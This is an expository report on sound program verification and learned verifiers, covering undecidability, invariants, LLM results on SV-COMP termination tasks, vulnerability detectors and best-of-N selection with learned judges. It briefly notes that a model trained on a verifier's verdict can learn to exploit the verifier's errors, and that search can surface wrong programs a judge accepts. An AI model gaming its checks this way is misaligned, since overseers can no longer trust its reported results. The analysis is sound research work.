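# Learned program verifiers and whether they can be sound

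## What is a sound verifier, and which parts of it could be learned?

A program verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a property, and answers "holds", "fails" or "unknown". The property may be that the program never divides by zero, that it always stops, or that its output is a sorted list. While a test runs the program on one input, a verifier reasons from the program's text, so a single answer can cover every input, even when there are infinitely many. Engineers have traditionally designed verifiers by hand. Researchers now also train them on data, or have an AI model do part of the work, which raises the question of whether anyone can still rely on the answer "holds". A verifier is called sound if it never answers "holds" when the property fails.

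Software errors are expensive and occasionally deadly. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that software failures cost the United States 1.56 trillion dollars in 2022. It also describes a routing fault at the telecom company Orange that cut off French emergency numbers for seven hours in 2021 and indirectly caused five deaths. Testing catches many such errors but misses others, such as a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that got through design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests.

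### States, runs and specifications

A program's state is the value of every variable at one moment and the point execution has reached in the code. Kalhauge's lecture notes *Introduction* treat a program as a step function from states to states. Running the program means applying this function repeatedly, which produces a sequence of states called a trace. A specification defines which starting states are allowed and what must be true of every trace that begins in one of them. The following small program contains both.

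```
assume n >= 0
x = 0
y = 0
while (x < n) { x = x + 1; y = y + 2 }
assert y == 2*n
```

The "assume" line restricts the inputs, and the "assert" line states what must be true at the end. For n = 3, the pair (x, y) takes the values (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the assertion succeeds. Without the assumption, n could be −1. The loop body would then never run, y would stay at 0, and the assertion would fail because 2n is −2.

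"The assertion never fails" is a safety property, meaning that no run reaches a bad state, so one finite run that reaches such a state is enough to refute it. Termination, the property that every run ends, generally can't be refuted by watching a run, however long, because a program that has run for an hour may stop in the next second.

A specification also assumes that the programming language has an exact meaning. Bernardi and colleagues write the same factorial function in OCaml and Haskell and compute the factorial of 30. Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml returns 458793068007522304 because its fixed-size integers overflow. In the running example, the variables are mathematical integers of any size.

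### Soundness, completeness and the cost of each error

A verifier takes a program P and a property φ and returns an answer V(P, φ). It is sound if, for every program in the stated class, V(P, φ) = "holds" implies that P has φ. It is complete if, for every such program, it answers "holds" whenever P has φ. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms using sets. For a given specification, if Y is the set of correct programs and Z is the set the verifier accepts, soundness is Z ⊆ Y and completeness is Y ⊆ Z. Under this definition, one wrongly accepted program for any specification makes the verifier unsound, so soundness is not an average over programs. *Sciduction* (2012) mentions a weaker, probabilistic version for verifiers that are sound "with high probability".

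If passing all the tests counts as a verdict of "holds", a test suite is also a verifier under these definitions, but an unsound one. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a function meant to recognise prime numbers, with a single test that checks its answer for 3. A function that returns true only when its input is 3 passes the test but is wrong about 5, 7 and every other prime.

Verification and bug-finding use "sound" differently because they ask opposite questions of the same tool. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) point out in *Static Program Analysis* that in bug-finding, people call a testing tool sound if every bug it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. Kalhauge notes that a sound analysis for rejecting buggy programs is the same thing as a complete analysis for finding bugs. In this report, a verifier is sound if the property is true of the program whenever the verifier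 answers "holds".

Soundness restricts only the "holds" answer because a false "holds" is more dangerous than a false alarm or an "unknown". A false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, but the inspection that follows usually exposes it. An "unknown" adds no information. A false "holds" ends the inspection, and the faulty program goes into use with a false guarantee. An optimising compiler that acts on a false fact may change what the program computes. Wilf and colleagues warn that when a verifier's verdict is the reward for training a model to write code, the model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

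The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) builds this asymmetry into its scoring. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the termination category. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns 0, a wrong "does not terminate" loses 16, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32, since it can put software with an infinite loop into service. This scoring still falls short of requiring soundness. Answering "terminates" raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 32/34, or about 94 percent, likely to be right, but a sound verifier can't give that answer if there is any chance it is wrong.

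### What no verifier can do

Turing proved the basic limit in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). In its modern form, the halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and input and always correctly reports whether the program will stop. Kalhauge gives a short version of the argument that none exists. Suppose there were such a procedure, does_halt. A program, main, could then call does_halt on main itself and keep looping for as long as the answer is yes. If does_halt answers yes, main runs forever, and if it answers no, main stops at once, so the answer is wrong in both cases.

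The construction also shows that any termination verifier that is sound and always finishes, even one that may answer "unknown", fails to prove some program that terminates. Let main loop for as long as the verifier answers "holds" about main. The verifier cannot answer "holds", because main would then run forever and the answer would be false. So it gives another answer, and main stops. This argument applies however the verifier was made. A neural network with fixed weights is a program, and if it draws random numbers, fixing the random seed makes it deterministic. Training on more data gives a different network, but the same construction produces a terminating program that the new network fails to prove.

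Rice's theorem (1953) extends the limit from halting to every property of a program's behaviour (as opposed to its text) that some programs have and others lack. No procedure decides such a property correctly for all programs. Møller and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the question of whether a variable always keeps the same value. Their example program sets x to 17, simulates an arbitrary computation, and sets x to 18 if the computation ends. Since x is constant exactly when the computation runs forever, a perfect detector of constants would solve the halting problem.

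Correctness is undecidable even for programs that always halt, and Møller and Schwartzbach give an argument for this as well. Suppose a procedure D decides, for any program that always halts, whether it can crash. From any program T, we can build a program S_T that takes an input w, runs T on T's own text for at most as many steps as w has characters, and crashes if T outputs "yes" within that time. S_T always halts, and some input makes it crash exactly when T eventually outputs "yes" on its own text. Now let M be the program that takes T, builds S_T, and outputs "yes" if D finds that S_T cannot crash. When M runs on its own text, it outputs "yes" exactly when S_M cannot crash, which is exactly when M does not output "yes" on its own text. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

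For a property of this kind, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program in a general-purpose language, because such a verifier would decide the property. For assertions, dropping the requirement that it finish is not enough. Trying more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually expose any program that can fail. If another procedure eventually confirmed every program that cannot fail, and no others, running the two side by side until one finished would also decide the property. A sound verifier for assertions therefore has to leave some correct programs unproved.

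The theorem does not apply to computers with a fixed amount of memory, because they have finitely many states and a checker could in principle visit them all. But a million bits of memory already allow 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, so this exception is of little practical use.

The limit concerns all programs, and much of what people write is easier than the worst case. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko built a termination prover that handles program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, and reported results on device driver routines from the Windows operating system. Length is a poor guide to difficulty. Møller and Schwartzbach show a loop of a few lines that halves even numbers and replaces an odd n by 3n + 1. Collatz conjectured in 1937 that the loop always reaches 1. By 2020 people had checked every starting value up to 2^68, but no one had proved the conjecture for all starting values.

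Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always answers "unknown" never makes a false claim, but such a verifier is useless. Møller and Schwartzbach describe the engineering task as answering yes as often as possible, but never wrongly, within a reasonable running time. A claim of soundness therefore means little without the number of programs that the verifier proves. Hand-written tools are not always sound either. Møller and Schwartzbach observe that modern analysers for real languages often give up soundness for precision and speed, for example in their treatment of reflection in Java, which lets a program inspect and call its own parts by name.

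### Proving the running example

To prove the assertion for every n, one needs a statement about the loop that does not depend on how many times it has run. This is a loop invariant. Write P for what is true just before the loop (n ≥ 0, x = 0, y = 0), B for the loop condition (x < n) and Q for the assertion (y = 2n). Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, state three conditions that an invariant I must meet to prove Q:

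- P implies I, so I is true at the start.
- If I and B are true before the loop body runs, I is true afterwards, so the body preserves I.
- I together with "not B" implies Q, so I is strong enough for the assertion when the loop ends.

The candidate invariant y = 2x is true at the start, since 0 = 2·0. The loop body preserves it, because adding 1 to x and 2 to y keeps the two sides equal. But the end of the loop guarantees only that x ≥ n, which together with y = 2x does not imply the assertion y = 2n. The state n = 3, x = 5, y = 10 satisfies both conditions and violates the assertion. No real run reaches that state, but y = 2x does not exclude it.

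Adding x ≤ n gives the invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ n", which meets all three conditions. At the start, x ≤ n is true because we assumed n ≥ 0. The loop body preserves it because the body runs only when x < n, which for integers means x + 1 ≤ n. At the exit, x ≥ n and x ≤ n, so x = n, and y = 2x becomes y = 2n.

Preservation is a stronger condition than truth. In every real run, y ≤ 2n is true each time execution reaches the loop, but the loop body does not preserve it. Starting from n = 3, x = 0, y = 6, one iteration gives y = 8, which exceeds 2n. The body must preserve the formula from every state that satisfies it, including states the program never reaches, so a machine can check this condition without running the program. For the same reason, a true formula inferred from test runs can still fail the check.

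None of this shows that the loop ends. With both assignments deleted from the body, "y = 2x and x ≤ n" would still meet all three conditions, but for n = 3 the program would loop forever without reaching the assertion. Proving termination requires a ranking function, which Kamath and colleagues define as an integer-valued expression over the program's variables that never goes below 0 and strictly decreases with every iteration. Here n − x works. It starts at n, the invariant x ≤ n keeps it from going below 0, and each iteration lowers it by 1. An integer cannot keep decreasing without eventually going below 0, so the loop ends.

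*A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) describes a three-page paper from 1949 in which Turing used invariants to prove a factorial program correct and a decreasing quantity to prove that it stops. Filliâtre's modern machine-checked version, *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has an outer loop with the invariant "0 ≤ r ≤ n and u = r!" and the decreasing quantity n − r, in almost exactly the same form as the example above. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, generalized the method by attaching a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control, and in 1969 Tony Hoare turned it into a logic with rules for each kind of statement.

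### How a classical verifier works

Much of a classical verifier's work consists of finding an invariant and checking it. To check a candidate, the verifier translates the three conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver looks for a state that violates a condition. For the candidate y = 2x, the strength condition becomes the query whether any integers satisfy y = 2x, x ≥ n and y ≠ 2n. The solver can return n = 3, x = 5, y = 10, a counterexample that shows what the candidate lacks. If the solver proves that no violating state exists, the condition holds for all states. If it gives up or runs out of time, the verifier answers "unknown". There is no comparably routine method for finding an invariant. Verifiers try formulas of fixed shapes, strengthen a candidate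 after each counterexample, or rely on the programmer to write the invariant into the code.

Abstract interpretation instead computes an invariant directly, by running the program on approximate sets of states. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* presents it as the formal theory of the approximation that undecidability makes necessary. In the simplest useful version, the analysis keeps an interval for each variable and updates the intervals using a rule for each program operation, called an abstract transformer. For example, the transformer for x = x + 1 turns [a, b] into [a + 1, b + 1]. At the head of the example's loop, the interval for x grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and would keep growing, so the analysis uses a step that Møller and Schwartzbach call widening to jump to [0, ∞]. The result is sound because it covers every state the program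 can reach, and the analysis finishes in finitely many steps. But the result cannot prove this assertion, because separate intervals for x and y cannot express y = 2x. An analysis that tracks linear equations and inequalities between variables can express the whole invariant, but it takes more time and memory.

### The verdict, the certificate and the procedure

Learning can enter this scheme in three places, and whether the result is sound is a different question in each.

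A model can supply the verdict. Sultan and colleagues gave language models C programs and asked whether each one terminates on all inputs. If a model answered "does not terminate", it also had to give a witness, a description of an infinite run that a separate tool could validate. They required no supporting evidence for "terminates", the answer whose errors do the most harm. On the running example, such a model outputs "holds" whether it worked out the relation between x and y or recognised a familiar-looking loop, so a user can judge the answer only by the model's record on other programs. It remains an open question whether anything short of a proof could justify trusting a learned verdict about a program that nobody else has examined.

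The model can instead propose a certificate, an object that lets a fixed, non-learned checker confirm the verdict for one program. In the example, the certificate consists of the invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ n" and the ranking function n − x. Kamath and colleagues use language models to propose invariants and ranking functions, which an existing tool, Frama-C, then checks, so soundness depends only on the checker. A bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false "holds". The open questions are mainly how many programs, and how difficult, a model can find certificates for, but also whether the checker is correct.

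The procedure itself, including the abstract transformers inside an analyser, can also come from training or from an AI model. Suppose a model has to produce the interval rule for y = y + 2. The exact rule turns [a, b] into [a + 2, b + 2]. A learned rule that gives [a, b + 2] is imprecise but sound, since it still covers every value that y can take. One that gives [a + 2, b + 1] leaves out b + 2, so an analyser that uses it may wrongly answer "holds" for any program that contains the instruction. The same rule is used for all programs, so checking its results on a few of them is only weak evidence that it is sound. A proof that it covers every possible value for every input interval would establish its soundness for all programs. The remaining questions for a learned procedure are whether anyone can prove its rules sound, and whether rules simple enough to prove are still better than handwritten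 ones.

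## How well do models do when they give the verdict themselves?

Researchers can measure how often a model's verdicts are right only on programs whose correct answers they already know, and for termination those answers are hard to get. An early attempt, Alon and David's *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination* (2022), used a graph neural network, which takes a graph built from the program as input. Sultan and colleagues note that the work used timeouts as a stand-in for non-termination. With a ten-second limit, a program that needs eleven seconds is labeled as non-terminating, so a network trained on such labels learns to flag slow programs along with endless ones. A program can also be wrongly labeled as terminating if it stops on every input tested but loops forever on an untested one.

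The SV-COMP programs have better labels. Beyer and Strejček (2025) explain in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* that each task comes with an expected result, and that competing teams can dispute tasks they think are invalid. The organisers remove the invalid ones before announcing the scores.

### The test

Sultan and colleagues used all 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About two thirds of them stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The programs range from small synthetic puzzles to real-world code. They are between 45 and 96,827 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), with an average of about 6,000.

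The researchers tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models with downloadable weights, Meta's CWM and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They added the older GPT-4o as a baseline because it answers without a long chain of reasoning first. They gave all five models the same prompt, with no tuning for the task. The prompt contained the program with numbered lines, two solved examples, and instructions to answer true for "terminates", false for "does not terminate", or null for "unknown". The researchers also warned the models that wrong answers lose points, with the largest penalty for wrongly answering true, and recommended null when in doubt.

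Each model answered 20 times per program. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they picked one of the 20 answers at random. In the second, they picked ten at random, ignored any "unknown" among them, and used the verdict the rest agreed on. If the ten included both "terminates" and "does not terminate", the verdict was "unknown". They repeated each calculation 100 times with fresh random draws.

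| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers must agree | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", ten must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

PROTON won the official competition with 3,685 points out of a possible 4,079, ahead of UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third under the ten-answer rule, but both would have finished behind UAutomizer with single answers. The comparison is approximate, because the models did not enter the competition or work under its limit of 15 minutes of processor time per program. The model scores are also for the 2025 generation and probably understate what newer models can do. The same three conventional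 tools finished in the same order in SV-COMP 2026.

The warnings in the prompt had little effect on the two best models, which almost never chose "unknown" themselves. Most of their caution came from the voting rule. Voting removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors that the model repeats. If each answer has an independent 50 percent chance of being wrong, all ten answers are wrong in about one of every 1,000 sets of ten. If the model misreads the program in the same way 95 percent of the time, all ten are wrong in 60 percent of sets, and the error becomes the unanimous verdict.

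Sultan and colleagues do not report the number of false "terminates" verdicts, but their other figures allow an estimate. In an average run with single answers, GPT-5 wrongly judged that roughly a dozen of about 800 programs that can run forever would terminate, and Qwen3-32B made the same mistake on about 200. With the voting rule, Qwen3-32B nevertheless scored higher than AProVE, a specialised termination prover.

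### Long programs and concurrent programs

Every model did worse on longer programs. Programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were about 4,400 and 6,800. Long programs also tend to have more variables and more deeply nested control flow, so Sultan and colleagues do not claim that length itself causes the errors. The pattern matters for practical use because most SV-COMP programs are smaller and more self-contained than industrial software.

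GPT-5's errors were also concentrated in certain types of program. It had almost no failures on the groups that test loops, arrays and recursion, and failed on 1.3 percent of the largest group, which makes up about a quarter of the set. It failed on 15 percent of a group of multi-threaded programs, which makes up about 6 percent of the set. Most of these failures were false alarms, in which it wrongly claimed that a program could run forever. Two groups had even higher failure rates, one of them 100 percent, but they contain very few programs.

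Concurrency is also hard for conventional verifiers. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and an assertion must hold in all of them. The correct verdict can also depend on the processor. Suppose x and y start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, the other sets y to 1 and then reads x, and the program asserts that at least one thread reads 1. The assertion holds under sequential consistency, where all steps happen in a single order that respects each thread's program. But common processors let a write wait in a buffer while the thread continues, so both threads can read 0 and the assertion can fail.

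*Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs* tests models under both kinds of rule. It covers versions of GPT, OpenAI's o1 models, Mistral's Large 2 and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, all older than GPT-5. The programs come from SV-COMP's collection of threaded C code and from 25 ARM litmus tests, which are tiny programs like the one above that show which orders a processor allows. A model that reasons about threads as if their steps happened one at a time can answer the first kind of question correctly and still approve code that fails on a real chip.

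### Correct verdicts without a valid proof

In the competition, a verdict of "does not terminate" is supposed to come with evidence. Ádám, Ayaziová and colleagues describe a standard form of this evidence, called a lasso, in *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation*. A lasso consists of a stem, which is a finite path from the start of the program to some point in a loop, and a cycle from that point back to itself. To show that the cycle can repeat forever, it is enough to find a set of states called a recurrent set. The stem must reach at least one state in the set, and from every state in the set the cycle must be able to lead back into the set. One of the solved examples in the prompt was a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even. The even numbers are a recurrent set for this loop, because an even number plus 2 is even.

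The models had to write their evidence, called a witness, as a graph of program points and transitions that contains a cycle. UAutomizer then checked whether the program has an infinite run that fits the graph. Only 41 percent of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a witness that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached 41 percent, CWM 31, GPT-4o 27 and Qwen3-32B 25. Formatting errors explain few of the failures. GPT-5 made none, and most of the rejected graphs were well formed but did not describe an infinite run that UAutomizer could confirm. Length mattered here too, as the programs for which GPT-5 gave a valid witness averaged about 4,900 tokens, while those where its verdict was right but its witness failed averaged 10,400.

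The 41 percent probably somewhat understates the model's ability to supply evidence, because Sultan and colleagues used one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several confirms it. Ádám and colleagues write that the witness format never had a precise definition for non-termination, and that validators sometimes accept witnesses that break its stated rules. The format even permits a witness that states only that the program cycles somewhere. A validator that confirms such a witness must find the infinite run itself, so for some accepted witnesses the validator may have done more of the work than the model.

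Conventional tools lose some points this way too, but fewer. *PROTON* (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that its tool correctly identified 627 non-terminating programs in SV-COMP 2024 and that validators confirmed 501 of its witnesses, or 80 percent. For UAutomizer, validators confirmed 537 out of 548. PROTON was the only tool to recognise 18 programs of around 1,000 lines each as non-terminating, but validators confirmed none of its witnesses for them.

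Sultan and colleagues tried a simpler answer format to separate the difficulty of the proof from that of the format. Instead of a graph, the model writes a condition on the inputs under which the program runs forever, which they call a divergence precondition. One of their examples takes two inputs, x and y, and loops while y is positive. Each iteration sets y to −x − 1 if x is negative and otherwise lowers y by 1. If x is −1, the first iteration sets y to zero and the loop ends. If x is −2 or less, each iteration sets y to a positive number. The program therefore runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0.

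A precondition is sound if the program runs forever on every input that satisfies it, and complete if it covers every input on which the program runs forever. In the example, "x < −5 and y > 0" is sound but incomplete, while "x < 0 and y > 0" is complete but unsound because it includes x = −1. Any sound precondition that some input satisfies is enough to prove that the program can run forever, but the test required one that was both sound and complete.

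The researchers chose 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs, and human annotators wrote the correct condition for each. The SMT solver Z3 then checked whether the model's condition was logically equivalent to theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the exact condition in 87 percent of single attempts and produced a correct graph in 80 percent. The corresponding figures were 82 and 75 percent for CWM, and 85 and 77 percent for Qwen3-32B. With three attempts, these two models, which have downloadable weights, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second set of 40 programs, whose conditions involve squares and products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 77 percent. Its main mistakes were omitting input checks that the program makes before the loop and giving a condition that was sound but too narrow.

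Changing the format therefore helped by only about seven points, and all three models had already done well with graphs on these programs. The much lower rate on the full set seems to come mainly from longer and harder programs. The experiment's scoring method also would not work on new code, because Z3 compared each answer with one that a person had already written. Without such an answer, a checker would have to prove that every input satisfying the condition leads to an infinite run, which is the original problem made easier by knowing the condition.

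The models may have seen the answers in training, because SV-COMP's programs and their expected results are public. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely. They cite the drop on longer programs, the success with the new precondition format, and the finding that renaming variables and functions did not hurt performance. They also take the invalid witnesses as a sign of incomplete reasoning rather than recall, but this argument is weak, because a model that had memorised only the verdicts would also fail to prove them. The renaming test used a different benchmark of simpler Python programs. The precondition results are better evidence, since those answers did not exist online, but they cover only short programs. It is still uncertain how much of the score on the full set would carry over to unpublished code.

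### What the score rewards

The competition requires no evidence for the verdict "terminates", from either models or conventional tools. A correct answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so answering "terminates" raises the expected score whenever the chance of error is below 1 in 17. An unsound tool can therefore outscore a sound one. For example, a tool that answers "terminates" on 1,000 programs and is wrong on 10 of them would score 990 × 2 − 10 × 32 = 1,660 points, while a sound tool that proves 800 of the programs and answers "unknown" on the others would score 1,600. The penalty does stop crude guessing, because a tool that always answered "terminates" on this test set would finish with a large negative score.

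A model whose witnesses often fail has less reason to answer "does not terminate" than "terminates". A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if its witness passes and nothing if it fails, and a wrong one loses 16. With GPT-5's witness rate of 41 percent and a chance of error p, the expected gain over "unknown" is 0.41(1 − p) − 16p, which is positive only when p is below about 1 in 40. To maximise its score, a model would therefore need more confidence to report an infinite loop than to rule one out. The prompt did not give the point values, so the tested models could not have calculated this, but training a model on this score would push it towards requiring that extra confidence.

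The penalty for an error also depends on the program's category. The organisers divide the termination tasks into four categories and give each the same weight in the final score, although one contains 34 programs and another 1,820. A false "terminates" takes about 550 points off the final total in the smallest category and about 10 in the largest.

In their slides on the competition, Beyer and Strejček (2025) describe the outcome that loses 32 points as "Missed bug (unsound analysis)". The best conventional tools also miss bugs this way. UAutomizer, which won the overall ranking for C programs in 2025, produced eight wrong proofs and solved 16,677 tasks correctly.

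PROTON, the winner in termination, has relied on a partly learned check that its developers call unsound. The 2024 version took the check from an earlier tool, described in *VeriFuzz 1.4* (Metta, Yeduru and colleagues, 2023). The tool first tries to prove that every loop finishes within a small, fixed number of iterations on any input. If that fails, a decision tree trained on a sample of SV-COMP programs predicts a small range of input values. The tool then checks whether all loops end within about 100,000 iterations for inputs in that range. If they do, it reports that the program terminates for all inputs.

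This check correctly solved 865 of the 1,043 terminating programs in SV-COMP 2023, and VeriFuzz won the category that year. It also approved Sunset.c, a program that stops for every input in the guessed range but runs forever for some inputs outside it. The version of PROTON that won in 2025 added another learned component, a small language model fine-tuned to propose ranking functions, which the tool then tests (Mukhopadhyay, Metta and colleagues, 2025, *PROTON 2.1*).

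## Why does a low error rate not make a verifier sound?

VeriFuzz's termination check was right about hundreds of programs, but one mistake, on Sunset.c, is enough to make it unsound. A learned verifier with no known mistakes is harder to judge, because it is unclear how much its correct results on test programs tell us about all other programs.

### From a sample to every program

Suppose a learned verifier answers all 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP correctly, and the tasks are independent random draws from the programs on which people will use it. If its true error rate is p, the chance of getting all 2,328 right is (1 − p)^2328. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.0013, so the perfect result only rules out error rates above roughly 0.13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, if every error is a wrong approval, the verifier would wrongly approve about 1,300 of a million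 new programs. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests, and no number of tests can lower it to zero.

Even the 0.13 percent bound is optimistic, because it counts programs that always terminate, for which the answer "terminates" can't be wrong. Only about 800 of the tasks have programs that can run forever, and for those the bound is about 0.37 percent. If half of the new programs could run forever, instead of a third as in the test set, the verifier could wrongly approve nearly 1,900 out of a million programs.

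The tasks are not independent either. Sultan and colleagues report that about 26 percent of them come from a group named "product-lines". A product line is a family of programs built from shared code with different features switched on, so a verifier that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Counting the group as one test raises the 0.13 percent to about 0.17 percent.

*Learning a Static Analyzer from Data* (Bielik, Raychev and Vechev, 2016) defines two kinds of correctness. An analyser is correct if, for every program in the language, its result covers everything the program can do. It is correct on a dataset if, for every program in a finite set, its result covers everything the program did on some chosen test inputs. A computer can check correctness on a dataset by running the programs, but this check leaves out most programs and most runs of the programs it includes.

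A wrong rule can pass a test by accident. In one example, a JavaScript program creates an object, stores it in b and then executes a = b, and the analyser must work out that a now refers to the same object. The right rule uses the right-hand side of the assignment. A rule that uses the variable declared in the previous statement gives the same answer, because that variable is also b. If the irrelevant line "var c = 1" is inserted between the two statements, this second rule uses c instead and gives the wrong answer.

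Machine learning practitioners usually guard against such accidents by preferring simpler models, which lowers the expected error on new data. Bielik and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for an analyser, because a simpler model tends to miss the language's corner cases. A model that ignores a case found in one program out of 100,000 loses almost no average accuracy, but it is unsound.

A verifier can be tested on far more programs, even three million, if a generator builds each one around a known infinite run, because nobody then has to label them. But the resulting bound on the verifier's error rate applies to the generator's programs, which may look little like the ones people write.

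### Programs unlike the test set

The best measurements of this problem come from vulnerability detectors, models that label a function as vulnerable or safe. If the property being checked is that a function has no vulnerability, a missed vulnerability is a false "holds" verdict. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained the detector LineVul on BigVul, a collection of functions from open-source C and C++ projects. LineVul missed 14 percent of the vulnerable functions in the part of BigVul held back from training, and 92, 99 and 100 percent of those in three other collections.

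The researchers also gathered 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and the Chromium browser, all disclosed after the training data ended. The version of LineVul trained on BigVul missed 65 percent of the vulnerable functions. A version trained on a different collection missed none, but only because it flagged almost everything. About 2 percent of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, the same share as in the whole set, so a flagged function was no more likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random. When the researchers paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, no trained detector labelled both correctly in more than 5.4 percent of pairs. The best of four language models with downloadable weights did so in 5.75 percent.

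Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, examined how accuracy declines as test functions become less similar to the training data. They trained CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They then measured each test function's distance from the nearest training function in the model's internal representation, and sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance. Accuracy fell from 83 percent in the nearest group to 48 percent in the farthest, where guessing would give 50 percent. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 68 to 54 percent with distance, but its average confidence fell only from about 81 to 78 percent, which would have given users almost no warning of the decline.

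Distance from the training data is a better warning of error, and a verifier could answer "unknown" on programs that are far away. The CodeBERT detector was right 72 percent of the time on the three nearest groups and 53 percent on the four farthest. But distance is only a rough guide. The detector was right 57 percent of the time on functions with newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which were the farthest from the training data, and 52 percent on functions from unfamiliar projects, which were closer.

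An error rate measured on one population of programs sets no limit on the rate in another, whatever the size of the model. Better training data may still reduce the drop in performance on unfamiliar code. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a drop of only 4 to 6 percent on unseen code, while an earlier benchmark found drops of over 40 percent for similar models. It credits clean, varied training data and a longer context window. These detectors are all small by 2026 standards, and larger models probably lose less on unfamiliar code.

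### Searching for a program that passes

People also use verifiers to choose programs. A model writes many candidates, and the user keeps one that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts only one in 1,000 wrong programs. If a task is so hard that all the candidates are wrong, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of accepting at least one of 3,000 independent candidates, in which case the user keeps a wrong program with a verdict of "holds".

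*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). If the user submits a random accepted candidate, the chance of success rises towards this share as the number of candidates grows, but never exceeds it. With t = 1 and f = 1 percent, this limit is about 50 percent when one candidate in 100 is correct, and 9 percent when one in 1,000 is. With the same verifier, an accepted candidate is therefore less likely to be correct on harder tasks, where fewer candidates are correct.

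The value of f also depends on which model writes the candidates. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, as the verifier and a more thorough set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a stronger model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs. An error rate measured on an older model's programs may therefore be far too low for a newer, stronger model.

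Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, built a toy version of such a search. For each of 60 tasks, they drew a hidden four-step program from six integer operations: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. A candidate's true score is the fraction of eight input-output pairs that it gets right. The learned verifier is a linear model that predicts this score without running the candidate, using only the candidate's length and the counts of each operation and each adjacent pair of operations. They fitted it to 1,000 random programs per task, then drew N candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

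They measure soundness by dividing the average true score of the candidate the model chooses by the average true score of the best candidate, which they find by running every candidate.

| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so any verifier, sound or not, gets the ratio of 1.00 in the first column. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from its denominator, the average true score when candidates are chosen by running them, which rose from 0.079 to 0.831. The average true score of the learned verifier's choices improved until about 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.104, still slightly above that of a random program.

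A linear model that counts operations is very little evidence about large language models, and the researchers' follow-up experiments weaken the result. In a larger toy language, the simple verifier's choices stopped improving but did not get significantly worse, and a stronger learned verifier's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write solutions to real Python problems, then had Haiku itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them without running them. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.73 with Haiku as the judge and from 0.86 to 0.82 with Sonnet, though the change with Sonnet could be chance.

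These experiments suggest that the problem can appear even when no one writes deceptive code. When the researchers asked a model for subtly wrong programs, most of the programs were correct. Ordinary samples were more misleading: on 13 percent of the problems where the samples differed in quality, at least one of 32 samples scored 0.8 or more with the Haiku judge but passed no more than a fifth of the tests.

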